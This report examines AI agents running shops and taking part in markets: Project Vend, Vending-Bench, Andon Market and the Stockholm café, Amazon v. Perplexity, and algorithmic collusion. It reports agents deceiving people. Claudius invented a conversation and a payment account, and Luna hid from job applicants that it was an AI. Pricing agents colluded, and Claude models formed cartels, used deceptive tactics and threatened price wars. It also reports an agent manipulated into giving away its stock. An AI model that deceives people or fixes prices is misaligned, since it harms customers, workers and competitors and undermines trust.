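In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout iPad. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

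Claudius lost money, largely because it was too agreeable. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its steepest loss came from buying a large batch of metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. It also offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up 99 per cent of its customers by one employee's estimate. When that employee questioned the discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

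Claudius also missed easy profits. A customer offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, and it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and refused orders for harmful ones. But at the end of March it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next day it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

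Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. The company also thought that clearer instructions and better business tools would prevent many of the mistakes.

### What the second phase changed

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius got those tools and newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Its stock records now always showed what each item had cost. It also had a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before placing special orders. It still had to check with a person before making a purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

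Anthropic says that requiring Claudius to follow set procedures was one of the most effective changes it made. Before quoting for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic published no profit figure for this change, and it altered the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

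Anthropic gave Claudius an AI "CEO" named Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

Refunds can cost far more than discounts. If a snack costs the shop $2.50 and sells for $4, the shop still makes 50 cents after a 25 per cent discount. If it refunds the full price and the customer has eaten the snack, it loses $2.50, the profit on five discounted sales. Anthropic concedes that the shop may have started making money in spite of its CEO, Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, so Cash was a poor check on Claudius. Another agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing and other goods,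 was more successful, and many of its products made a decent profit.

The agents still had trouble with the law. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents each, with one side paying the other any difference from the January price. If onions had risen to 80 cents, the shop would have owed the engineer $60. The Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans this kind of contract, and Cash cancelled the plan only after another employee pointed this out. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

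Anthropic also lent the system to *The Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters tested the setups from both phases. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

### A simulated year

Project Vend could not compare models fairly, because the customers and the tools kept changing. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 gives every model the same simulated vending machine, $500 and one simulated year. The agent orders stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Some suppliers try to take advantage of it, some deliveries never arrive, and some customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. (In a variant called Vending-Bench Arena, agents compete with one another.)

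Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would end the year with about $63,000. This figure is a calculation, not a person's actual score on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the results, says even the best models reach only a small fraction of it.

Newer models do not always do better. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* reported that Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Andon Labs also judged Opus 4.8 better aligned than other recent Claude models. A final balance includes money gained by deceiving customers as well as money earned honestly, so the model with the lower score could still be the better choice to run a shop. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so this comparison does not show which model leads in late 2026.

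Project Vend doesn't offer a better comparison between agents and people, because no person ran any of its machines. Sales were also so small that even an excellent manager would have had little room to stand out. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 from seven vending machines, or about $2,000 each.

### Andon Market

A real shop gives a manager more scope. Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, has said that Luna has full autonomy apart from the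 lease, but according to Moneywise, Andon Labs still approves significant purchases.

Luna found its staff by advertising jobs and interviewing applicants by phone. It chose not to tell some applicants that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarizes Andon Labs' own account. It also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan by mistake, according to *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident database.

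The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a reporter's visit in April, when the shop had far too many candles, two boxes of a knock-off Connect Four game and no price tags. Luna had planned for customers to phone it for prices, but the staff overruled it and labelled the goods. Luna still set the prices, and charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb with a printed price of $25. It ordered much of its stock from Amazon, where customers could also shop themselves. Months after opening, the shop still had no permits for its awning and sign. Luna did better with local artists and traders, who now sell tea, ceramics and children's books in the shop on terms it negotiates.

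Soon after the shop opened, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders were right. In September, Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that, after about four months, the shop had taken in about $25,000 from 800 items and had just under $62,000 of its original $100,000 left. Running the AI models had cost about $26,000, which was more than the shop's revenue, so it would have lost money even if its stock, premises and staff had been free.

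The full loss is probably larger than the fall in the balance. If the shop took in $25,000 and its balance still fell by $38,000, it spent about $63,000. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $30,000 over four months. Rent and AI costs would leave only $7,000 for fitting out the shop, buying stock and paying at least two people, so Andon Labs is probably paying some of the costs from another account.

Luna is only partly to blame for this loss. Sales of about $6,250 a month would not cover that rent under any manager, Andon Labs chose the premises, and many new shops lose money at first. The AI costs are harder to excuse. Anthropic wrote after the first phase of Project Vend that an AI manager doesn't have to be perfect, only competitive with people at a lower cost. Luna's models cost about $6,500 a month, a rate of $78,000 a year, which is enough to pay a human shop manager in many places. Cheaper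 models could change that comparison, even if Luna got no better at the job.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona hired the baristas, set the menu prices and applied for food permits, according to Business Today (2026).

In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of a "Hall of Shame" shelf where the baristas displayed such purchases to customers. A person who had worked in a kitchen would be unlikely to make either mistake, but Mona could order sensibly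 only if it had the right facts about the kitchen and used them.

PYMNTS's headline, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), is a cheerful summary of the café's first two weeks. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, from about the same time, reports more than $5,700 in sales but less than $5,000 left of the original budget. Some of the money spent would have gone on one-off opening expenses, so the early figures do not show whether the café could eventually cover its costs.

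### An agent dismisses a worker

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss a shop worker, the first such decision by an AI manager that the company knew of. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook that required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). But Luna lost track of the handbook, and for months it only issued warnings and arranged extra training.

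Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was right for the job. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning, then agreed to dismissal after further prompting. It then suggested that a person should tell the worker. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Andon Labs replayed the case with other models and reported that the most advanced ones also chose dismissal, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays included the same prompts, they show how models answer a leading question, not whether they would notice the lateness unprompted, which Luna did not do. Accounts differ on which model made the decision. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star names Opus 4.8.

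Petersson said a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner. He also worried that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, which could make later AI managers worse to work for. But in Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), a colleague of the dismissed worker called Luna "a damn near non-entity" and said the job was the easiest he had ever had. He was more concerned that the shop was not making money.

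The agent's forgetfulness happened to help the worker here, but an agent that loses its own handbook could easily lose a record of approved leave too, and treat the absence as misconduct. One fix would be for the software to show the agent the attendance rules and each worker's record every week, much as Project Vend's procedures made Claudius check its costs.

Luna's staff had protection from such errors because Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. That is a sensible way to run an experiment on people's jobs. It also means that the trial cannot show how workers would fare under an agent whose owner simply carried out its decisions. (Who would be liable for such a business is a separate legal question.)

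### What a subsidised shop can show

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the startup behind it. The criticism has some merit, since losing $38,000 may be a cheap way to get worldwide press coverage, and an owner who benefits from the publicity can keep open a shop that another owner would close. But Andon Labs also publishes the shop's finances and Luna's instructions, and much of the evidence against its agents comes from the company itself.

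Publicity probably makes Luna's sales overstate how well it managed the business. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from 13 days after the opening, Luna acknowledged that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI and that this would not sustain a three-year lease. Human help has a similar effect, because the accounts don't show the losses that staff prevented by putting up price labels and stopping illegal deals. The failures are therefore stronger evidence of the agents' ability than the sales are. Claudius and Luna both lost track of rules they had set themselves, even with people on hand to correct them.

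A fairer test would pair each agent-run shop with a similar one run by a person, with the same budget and the same kind of staff. It would charge both shops for every hour of help from head office and continue after press coverage had faded. Another startup, Skyfall AI, plans something closer to an ordinary business. It wants to buy a small software or online retail company for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it, according to *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026). The company would already have customers and past accounts, so outsiders could compare its profits before and after the agent took over, if Skyfall AI published them and counted the work its own staff did.

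## How cheap search and control of agents reshape markets and firms

Agents may change markets sooner as customers than as shopkeepers. An agent can compare far more sellers than a person has time to, but agents have not yet shown that they can run a shop as well as a person can.

### What cheap quotes are worth

Suppose many shops sell the same headphones, at prices spread evenly from $80 to $120. A buyer who asks one shop at random pays $100 on average. If she asks *n* shops and takes the lowest quote, she expects to pay:

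80 + 40/(*n* + 1)

The formula works because *n* random prices split the $40 range into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average size, and the lowest price is one gap above $80.

Each extra quote saves less than the one before. The fourth lowers the expected price by $2 and the fifth by only $1.33. If a quote takes $1.50 worth of her time, she should stop at four. She then expects to pay $88, plus $6 worth of her time. An agent that gets quotes for one cent each should ask 62 sellers, since the 62nd quote still saves slightly more than a cent. The expected price falls to about $80.63 and the search costs 62 cents, so her total cost drops from $94 to $81.25.

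Easy access to quotes helps the buyer only if the agent collects and compares them. In Microsoft's simulated market, most models contacted only a few businesses and usually took the first offer. An agent that did the same in this example would pay $100 on average, $12 more than the buyer would pay after collecting four quotes herself.

### Why prices may not fall that far

The calculation holds the shops' prices fixed, but sellers would respond. A shop charging $100 has the lowest quote about one time in eight when buyers collect four, but practically never when they collect 62, so it has to cut its price or rely on customers who don't compare prices. Suppose the headphones cost the shop $75 and 30 customers would pay $120 without looking elsewhere. Those customers bring in $1,350 of profit, and the shop would have to sell 270 pairs at $80 to earn as much. It may well keep charging $120 and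 leave buyers who use agents to other shops. Sellers' own software might also keep prices high through collusion.

Many economists expected the internet to end price dispersion, the spread of prices for the same product, because buyers could easily find the cheapest seller. Shahidi and colleagues note that this largely didn't happen. They suggest that people's time may have become more valuable as they became more productive, so the time spent searching still mattered. Agents would remove that obstacle, but price dispersion has other causes that don't depend on the buyer's time, so it may persist.

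Easier search can raise prices when products differ. It helps buyers find what suits them as well as what costs least, and a seller can charge more to someone who would dislike the alternatives. Suppose a secondhand bookshop has an old repair manual for which passers-by would pay $5. If the shop lists it online, someone restoring the machine it covers may find it and pay $40. Shahidi and colleagues cite research in which easier search raised the prices of differentiated products and made those prices vary more. They think agents could strengthen the effect by matching people to products more closely.

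Sellers can also make their offers hard to compare. A shop might list the headphones at $80, then add charges for delivery and a compulsory case at checkout. If the agent has to go through each shop's checkout to learn the full price, a quote might cost 60 cents instead of one cent. The agent should then stop after seven quotes and expect to pay $85, which reverses more than half of the fall in price from $88.

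Agents should make it harder for sellers to profit from customers' mistakes. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of phone contracts, which many people choose after misjudging how much they will use the phone. An agent with last year's bills could pick the right plan, and the phone company would lose the profit it made on the wrong one.

Personalised pricing, or charging each buyer based on what they would pay, could hurt buyers. Suppose three people value a pair of headphones at $120, $105 and $85, and each pair costs the seller $80. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, it makes the most at $105, selling two pairs for a profit of $50. The first buyer gains $15 and the third doesn't buy. If the seller knew each person's limit, it could charge just under it, sell three pairs and make almost $70. The economy as a whole would gain $5, but the buyers would lose almost $15.

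An agent often knows the most its user will pay, and in bargaining experiments some agents told the seller. A better agent would keep that limit secret, or not reveal whom it was buying for. Shahidi and colleagues compare this to Disney, which bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that owners would not raise their prices. Rival quotes also protect the buyer, since no seller can charge $120 to someone whose agent has found the same headphones for $82. Both protections depend on an agent that looks beyond one shop and does not report to it.

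### Whose agent the customer uses

Users can bring their own agent to a marketplace (a user-supplied agent) or use one that belongs to the marketplace (a platform-supplied agent). Shahidi and colleagues call the second kind a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes that a bowling alley lends its customers.

In May 2026 Amazon put its own shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). James (2026), in *Amazon debuts text-to-shop AI agent feature*, reported that by November the assistant could take orders by text message, complete purchases and show products from other websites. A shopper could instead send an outside agent to Amazon, such as the one in Comet, a web browser made by the startup Perplexity.

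| | User-supplied agent | Platform-supplied agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the user's instructions | The agent's provider; the platform sees only what the agent shares | The platform |
| What the agent can draw on | Public pages, and the user's preferences and history from many sites | The platform's own data and tools |
| Which sellers it can compare | Those on any site that lets it in | Those the platform chooses to include |
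| Who can steer the choice | The provider | The platform |
| Main practical weakness | Platforms can slow it down or block it | The user cannot take it elsewhere |

An outside agent saves the platform computing costs and may reduce its liability. But the platform learns less about its customers, has fewer chances to steer them towards products it prefers, and can lose them more easily. Shahidi and colleagues also imagine mixtures of outside and platform agents, such as a user's general-purpose agent that asks Walmart's specialist agent for help, or one that bypasses Walmart and deals directly with a manufacturer.

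### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

In 2026, the dispute over outside agents reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. In the court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) explains how Comet's agent, the Assistant, shops on Amazon. The agent takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

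Amazon told Perplexity before the release of its Comet browser that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity released Comet anyway, and chose not to label the browser's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise the agent and block it. Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update to evade it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the browser's label to get round a block.

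Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued, though the judge had indicated it was a close call. The Ninth Circuit paused the order during the appeal.

To win under the federal law, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The outcome of the appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

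Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions are Perplexity's because the Assistant acts autonomously and Perplexity's servers direct it. Amazon relied on an earlier case in which the court held a company liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Perplexity replied that none of its computers ever contacted Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address, and argued that the software has no intent beyond the user's instructions.

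On 4 August the panel sided with Perplexity and threw out the order. Smith reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the user had gained access with the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity had not entered Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. Because the statute is mainly criminal, the court also had to resolve any ambiguity against liability, and it worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime.

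The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for instance, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. The court considered this more abstract than the harm in an earlier case, where a company could not deliver goods it had already promised to new customers. It was also unsure how much shoppers would blame the Assistant for a worse experience, since they had chosen to use it.

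Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences" (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead. It also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

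Perplexity's victory is narrow. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a civil wrong. The court's reasoning also depends on Comet's design. If an agent browsed from its provider's own servers, it would contact Amazon's computers directly, and the provider could not use Perplexity's main argument. Smith added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms its users agree to.

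### Letting agents in or keeping them out

Amazon has used that route against Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. In September, shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon began seeing a notice that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

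Amazon also tells outside software to stay away through robots.txt, a public file listing the programs a website does not want. By November 2025 the file covered crawlers linked to Meta, Google and Perplexity, and Amazon then added the crawler ChatGPT uses to fetch live information, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file has no legal force and that a program can ignore it. Shops that accept ChatGPT Wallet, by contrast, have to let at least OpenAI's agents through.

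Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should identify themselves and accept a restaurant's refusal to take part. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

Amazon has good reason to want to know when software is using a customer's account. But it can block agents that identify themselves, and it has a motive to do so because it has a competing agent and an advertising business to protect. Requiring agents to identify themselves would therefore favour platforms unless platforms also had to admit agents that meet reasonable conditions. Shahidi and colleagues want regulators to require that outside agents and platforms can work together. They leave open whether agents' providers should pay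 for the platform data their agents use, because platforms that earn nothing from the data may stop maintaining it well.

### Who pays for the agent

Human agents often take a percentage of the deal, partly because good ones are scarce. Software is cheap to copy, so Shahidi and colleagues expect fees for AI agents to be lower, except where spending more on computing keeps improving the result. Where it doesn't, they think agents may be free to use and funded by advertisers, like search engines and social media, or bundled with a phone or a delivery service. Other providers may charge a subscription, a fee for use, or both.

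Each arrangement gives the provider some reason to act against the user's interests. Suppose two shops sell the same washing machine, one for $560 and the other for $590, and only the more expensive shop pays the provider a 5 per cent commission. If the provider sends the user there, it earns $29.50 and she pays $30 more than she needed to. Advertising creates a similar conflict, except that the shop pays for prominent placement rather than for each sale.

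Usage fees give the provider a reason to do more work than is worthwhile for the user. If she pays a cent for each headphone quote, collecting 200 quotes instead of 62 lowers the price by another 44 cents but adds $1.38 in fees. Subscriptions, which look safest, rely on customers leaving a provider that serves them badly, and customers may not notice bad service. The buyer who paid $590 never saw the $560 offer, and the participants in Anthropic's Project Deal hardly noticed when a weaker model represented them.

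A marketplace can steer agents that it neither owns nor pays, even when the agents' provider is loyal to its users. In the mock-shop experiments, the shop's "Overall Pick" tag raised sales as much as a large price cut. A marketplace can give such a tag to whichever product makes it the most money.

### A duty of loyalty

Wagman, who founded an AI company, proposes that consumers' agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty. The proposal is modeled on financial regulation, which requires brokers and advisers to disclose conflicts of interest and act in their clients' best interests. Wagman wants enforceable standards on whose interests an agent serves and how it discloses paid influence, with independent checks that it followed the user's mandate.

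Those checks would have to distinguish disloyalty from error. An agent that picks the $590 machine may be favoring a shop that pays a commission, or it may have missed the cheaper listing. An auditor could not tell which from one purchase, but could run the same purchase hundreds of times and change only which shop pays the commission. If the agent's choices shifted toward whichever shop was paying, the auditor would have good evidence of bias without needing to understand the model. The auditor would have to repeat the test after each update, since an update can change how the model chooses.

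It is also unclear who should owe a duty of loyalty. Few people expect loyalty from a shop assistant, and a shop's own agent arguably does the same job. Problems arise when an agent supplied by a platform presents itself as the customer's adviser, or when a user's own agent takes money from shops.

An agent's loyalty to each user can conflict with the interests of users as a group. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI biases its recommendations to push down a monopolist's price. Suppose every user values a product at $100 and its only seller charges $95. A loyal agent recommends it, because the user gains $5. If the agent instead refused to recommend it above $85, a seller that depended on the agent's users would cut the price to $85, as long as that covered its costs. Each user would then gain $15. A strict duty to do the best for each user in each purchase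 would forbid that refusal.

### Why firms could shrink or grow

Lower search costs also affect what firms buy from one another. In Coase's theory, firms weigh the cost of managing work internally against the cost of contracting for it outside, and agents could lower both.

Suppose an appliance shop can have its own technician repair a machine for $60, plus $15 of a manager's time. An outside specialist charges $50, but finding one, agreeing on terms and checking the work costs another $30. The shop does its own repairs because they cost $75 instead of $80. If agents cut that $30 to $5, the outside repair costs $55, so the shop closes its repair department and gets smaller.

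Agents could equally make the shop larger. Suppose it now pays a courier $40 for each delivery, including the cost of arranging it. Its own driver would cost $30 per delivery, plus $15 to manage. If agents cut the management cost to $2, the shop can deliver for $32, so it buys a van and makes its own deliveries.

If agents made both contracting and managing almost free, a firm would choose between doing work itself and hiring it out by comparing the cost of the work itself. It would hire the specialist to do the repairs for $50 rather than do them in-house for $60. Whether firms then became larger or smaller overall would depend on how large a specialist has to be to work cheaply.

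Hadfield and Koh see reasons to expect large firms. Economists have long argued that firms can grow only so large because people are hard to coordinate. People can pass on only so much of what they know, and they may shirk. Agents can share information almost instantly, and developers might design them not to shirk. Agents may also improve as they work, because each job produces training data and a firm can copy an improvement to all its agents at once. The firm that does the most work would then improve the fastest, and its costs would keep falling as it grew.

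The same forces could lead a firm to expand into new industries. Skills that an agent learns in one field may transfer to another, and cheaper coordination would let one firm manage a wider range of skills. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split. As organisational costs fall, the model economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

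These are theories, and Koh helped to write both the survey and the model of sudden change. They assume that agents coordinate well, but Anthropic's AI "CEO" had many of the same weaknesses as its shopkeeper. The advantage may also go to the firm that develops the agents. If thousands of shops rent agents from the same developer, and the developer learns from all of them, small shops could survive while the agent industry became more concentrated. Shahidi and colleagues see a risk of such concentration if successful providers need their own models, because training one has high fixed costs.

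The evidence from 2026 is limited. In the Diagon testbed, agents did better by hiring one another than by doing the work themselves, which is consistent with the argument for buying over making. But a small market of software agents cannot show what happens to companies with staff, premises and customers.

Testing the theories on real companies will require more than a count of employees. A firm that replaces 50 workers with agents and doubles its sales has shrunk if size is measured by employees but grown if it is measured by sales. Its share of the market's sales would show whether the industry is becoming more concentrated, and the share of its costs that goes to outside suppliers would show whether it is making more itself or buying more.

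## How agents fix prices

Collusion is coordination between competitors that keeps prices above the competitive level, with or without an explicit agreement. It tends to be unstable because each seller can gain by undercutting the others. The number of sellers in a market affects how easily they can collude.

### When a price agreement holds

Suppose three vending machines stand side by side and sell the same drink, which costs their owners $1.50 a bottle. Customers buy 300 bottles a day from whichever machine is cheapest. If the owners compete, they undercut one another until the price is close to $1.50 and nobody earns much. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and earns $65 a day.

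An owner who drops to $2.14 sells all 300 bottles and earns $192 that day. Suppose the other two respond by selling at cost for good, so the cheat never makes a profit again. Let *d* be the owner's patience from one day to the next, on the same scale as in Rubinstein's bargaining formula. Keeping the agreement is worth:

65 + 65*d* + 65*d*² + … = 65/(1 − *d*)

The agreement holds if this is at least 192. In general, each seller's patience must satisfy:

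*d* ≥ 1 − (profit from keeping the agreement)/(profit from undercutting once)

Here *d* must be at least 1 − 65/192, or about 0.66. With ten machines instead of three, each owner would earn $19.50 a day from the agreement, and *d* would have to be at least about 0.90.

Almost everyone is patient enough to wait one day, so in practice the agreement depends on how long cheating goes unnoticed. An owner with a daily patience of 0.99 would keep the agreement if the others noticed a price cut within a month, but not if they took two months. Software that checks rivals' prices every minute removes nearly all of that delay.

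The punishment also has to take away enough profit to deter cheating. If the other owners merely match the $2.14 price, the cheat still earns $64 a day, only $1 less than before. Cheating brings in an extra $127 on the first day, so it pays unless *d* is above 0.99.

### Pricing software before language models

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that software could learn to collude by itself. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices, keeps a running estimate of the profit each one leads to, and gradually comes to choose the most profitable. Their programs competed in a simulated market and could not communicate, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other cut its own for several rounds and then slowly raised it again. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls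 such results autonomous algorithmic collusion, because no person designed the software to collude.

Evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in pricing habits, such as how often a station changed its price. Profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted. If the software were simply better at judging what drivers would pay, margins should have risen at isolated stations too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. But this result depends on having identified the adopters correctly, and the researchers could not observe how the programs worked.

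### Two agents and a price

Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit it. Language models come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether these models also collude, and they have since extended the study to newer models.

Two agents built on GPT-4 each set the price of one firm's product for 300 rounds. The products were similar but not identical, so the cheaper firm sold more without taking every customer. Each round, an agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions, in everyday language, were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor also being software. The agents could not message each other.

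With a cost of $1, the study's demand formula implies a competitive price of about $1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92 and earn roughly 50% more than the two firms would by competing. Across 42 runs, the agents consistently and quickly set prices above the competitive level.

How high the agents set prices depended on a few words in the prompt. Half the runs used a version that repeated that profit was important and told the agent to avoid "actions which undermine profitability". The other half used a version that encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. The first version led to much higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly. When asked, agents with that prompt also correctly answered that lower prices sell more, so the difference did not come from missing information. A shopkeeper could write either version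 without intending to fix prices.

Fish and colleagues found similar results when they varied the demand for the two products, paired different kinds of pricing agent, or used GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning. The same thing happened in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) looked at sellers that chose how much of several goods to supply, and found that they divided the market between them, which can keep prices up without anyone naming a price.

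### How agents collude without communicating

One explanation is that the agents reward and punish each other through prices. In the GPT-4 runs, an agent tended to lower its price after its competitor did, and the response faded over several rounds. This is the kind of response the patience condition requires, though it is milder than selling at cost for ever. Cheating is also less tempting when products differ. In this market, a firm that undercut a joint price of $1.92 would earn at most $41.20 in that round instead of $33.70, and then $22.30 a round under ordinary competition, so collusion would need a patience of only about 0.4.

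The agents also seem to have started out wary of price wars. Fish and colleagues tested whether this wariness raises prices by rewinding runs to an early round, erasing an agent's notes and inserting a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had in the original run. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so wariness is unlikely to fully explain the high prices. The source of the wariness is unknown, though business writing in the models' training data is one plausible candidate.

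Some of the high prices may be mistakes. Agents with the first prompt wrote less about experimenting and undercutting, so they may never have found out what a lower price would earn. They sometimes charged more than a monopolist would, which costs both firms money, so even a cartel would have no reason to do it. Customers pay too much either way, but a remedy aimed at punishment strategies wouldn't help when an agent overcharges because it hasn't explored other prices.

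Firms including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu now use pricing tools built on generative AI. Fish and colleagues also cite research by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang showing that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. That could reflect collusion, better knowledge of customers, or other differences between firms that buy such software and those that don't.

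### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Agents that can email one another have a simpler way to collude. Vending-Bench Arena is Andon Labs' competitive version of its single-agent vending test. Each model runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. The models can send messages, trade goods and transfer money, and customers nearly always pick the cheapest option.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). When one competitor, GPT-5.2, ran short of stock, Opus sold it goods at markups of 22 to 75 per cent.

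Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and had dropped their deceptive tactics. But it still accepted one proposal to fix prices, raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent, and threatened a price war against sellers who broke the agreement. Its reasoning before accepting described this as only "tacit price coordination", even though it then agreed by email.

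Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in five games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the reasoning quoted in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 first rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Fable 5 finished last. GPT-5.5, which had joined cartels in an earlier test, turned down every invitation in these games.

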